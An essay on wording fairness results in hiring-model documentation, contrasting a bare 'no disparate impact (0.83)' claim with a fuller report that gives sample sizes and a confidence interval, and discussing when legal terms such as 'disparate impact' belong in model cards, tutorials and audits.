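Developers often publish a model card, a short document that describes what a model is for, how they tested it and where it may fail. If the card for a hiring model contains the line "no disparate impact (0.83)", a reader can't tell which groups the developers compared, how many people they tested or what the number measures. The word "no" also seems to cover every group, although the developers may have checked only one.

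Here is a more informative version, with invented figures:

> Between January and March 2026, 522 people applied for warehouse jobs at the company's Ohio sites. The figures below cover the 500 who gave their sex as male or female. At a cut-off of 0.6, version 3 of the model advanced 144 of 300 men (48%) and 80 of 200 women (40%). The women's selection rate was 0.83 times the men's (95% confidence interval: 0.68 to 1.02). At the men's rate, 16 more women would have reached a recruiter. The team has not compared applicants by race, age or disability, checked whether the scores predict job performance, or tested alternative models. No lawyer has assessed these results.

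The confidence interval makes the largest difference. If the team repeated the test on many new samples of applicants, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true ratio. For selection rates $p_w$ and $p_m$ among $n_w$ women and $n_m$ men, an approximate interval for the ratio runs from

$$\frac{p_w}{p_m}\,e^{-1.96s} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{p_w}{p_m}\,e^{1.96s}, \qquad \text{where } s = \sqrt{\frac{1-p_w}{n_w p_w} + \frac{1-p_m}{n_m p_m}}.$$

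Here $s$ is about 0.105, so the data are compatible both with a ratio of 0.70, which the four-fifths rule would flag, and with equal selection rates. The original line reported a pass even though the data couldn't show whether the true ratio was at least 0.80. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would be 0.78 to 0.89. The team could then be fairly sure that the true selection rates differed, but it still couldn't be sure whether their ratio was above or below 0.80.

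The sentence about the 16 women describes the gap in terms of its possible harm. The list of missing checks is useful to a lawyer because evidence of job performance and alternative models would matter in the later steps of a disparate impact claim. It also shows other readers what not to infer from the figures.

The longer version has drawbacks, since people skim model cards and a company may not want to publish a list of things it hasn't done. If there is room for only one line, the team could write "women advanced at 0.83 times the men's rate (95% interval 0.68 to 1.02; 500 applicants)" and put the rest in an appendix. That is still much better than the original, and it doesn't need a legal term.

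### What practitioners ask for

Developers may resist this kind of wording because their companies want a clear answer. When He and colleagues designed a monitoring system with the recruitment platform InfoJobs, the platform's developers, product managers and lawyers wanted recommended thresholds that would trigger alerts about potential discrimination. They also wanted dashboards and reports that could serve as "verifiable documentation of compliance" with the EU's AI Act, so that staff wouldn't have to do the same work twice. They saw the tools as a possible selling point.

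These business requirements are sensible, but together they could lead users to treat an early warning system as certification that they haven't discriminated. The legal researchers on the project explained that a court could find discrimination even when a metric looked fair. The resulting design lets users set their own thresholds but has them document the assumptions behind each one. It also reports margins of error, because the InfoJobs team worried about drawing conclusions from too few candidates. In its trial, the system processed 1,778,532 applications for 8,429 job offers, an average of 211 per offer, so some groups will be very small once an employer divides the applicants by sex and ethnicity.

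Legal concerns also determined what the team could measure. Because of data protection law, the system relies on data that candidates volunteer, so a compliance report that gives only the final ratio would not show how much that ratio depends on who chose to answer.

InfoJobs is one company, and it helped design the system, so its wishes may not be typical. For a broader study of the same difficulty, *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), McKane Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or in related jobs. They asked about legal and other obstacles to obtaining demographic data. Without that data, a team can't measure the gap, whatever it calls the metric.

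Neither study tests whether a metric's name affects what people do with it. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving some developers a report with the label "disparate impact: 0.83, pass" and others the same figure as a "selection rate ratio", then comparing how many in each group would release the model without further checks.

### The case for keeping legal terms

The main argument for using legal terms is that companies are subject to the law whether or not their engineers mention it. For example, New York City requires audits that report an "impact ratio". If a company gives that figure another name, the city and applicants will find it harder to check whether the company has complied.

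Legal terms also help lawyers find what they need. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, quotes the employment lawyer Cara Crotty, who expects claimants to focus on the employer that used a hiring tool rather than the company that built it. Crotty advises employers to make sure their vendor contracts cover documentation, data retention and cooperation with audits. But if the vendor's report describes a result only as "selection rate ratio: 0.76", a lawyer who searches the report for "adverse impact" won't find it, and an employee who reads it may not realise that a lawyer should see it.

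A company can also use neutral language to avoid a problem. If engineers record a racial gap as a "performance variation", it may be left on a list of minor faults for months. The phrase "disparate impact" is more alarming, but sometimes alarm is warranted, because the employer could be building up liability in the meantime, particularly in states that have strengthened their laws. According to SHRM, New York and New Jersey recently expanded disparate impact liability, while Illinois and Maryland passed legislation codifying it.

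These are good reasons to tell readers when a figure may have legal consequences, but weaker reasons to name the figure after the legal theory. Documentation could solve the search problem with a cross-reference, such as "US employment lawyers may use this ratio as evidence of adverse impact, which also depends on other facts." Fairlearn's list of synonyms comes close to this, but it presents "disparate impact" as another name for the metric without explaining the difference there.

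Uncovering hidden legal exposure takes a procedure as well as better terminology. A company could require its engineers to report any large gap between groups in a hiring, lending or housing system to a lawyer, whatever they call it. That would catch more cases than relying on engineers to choose the right legal term, especially since many have learned the wrong meaning.

### Where a legal term belongs

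A legal term belongs in a technical document when the document has to answer a legal question or follow a legal definition. Someone who knows the relevant law should supply or check the term and name the country or state and the date. Engineers should supply the facts that the term depends on.

| Document | Suitable wording | Who is responsible for the legal part |
|---|---|---|
| Function name or chart label | A neutral description, such as "selection rate ratio" | Nobody, since it needs no legal term |
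| Tutorial | The neutral name, with a note on which law uses a similar figure | A lawyer checks the note |
| Public model card | The data, groups, rates, uncertainty and limits | A lawyer checks any statement about compliance |
| Report that a law requires | The term in that law, with its definition | A lawyer confirms that the law applies and that the calculation follows it |
| Legal assessment | "Disparate impact" or "indirect discrimination", with the evidence on justification and alternatives | A lawyer writes it |

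Small open-source projects rarely have a lawyer, so their tutorials should usually leave out legal conclusions. They can still link to a regulator's explanation.

Ogletree Deakins would go further than the table and have lawyers direct any analysis of selection rates from the start, so that privilege covers it. That would protect the employer, but it could also keep the results from the engineers who need to fix the model, and it would be hard to combine with a public model card. An employer could instead have its engineers keep an ordinary record of the tests and ask a lawyer for a separate, confidential opinion on what the results mean. A claimant might one day read the engineers' record. That risk seems reasonable for an employer that wants to find out whom its model disadvantages, though many employers' lawyers will disagree.

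Somebody also has to keep the legal notes up to date. A tutorial on credit models could accurately have said in March 2026 that the federal lending regulation recognised an "effects test". By the end of July that statement was wrong, although the accompanying code still calculated the same ratio.
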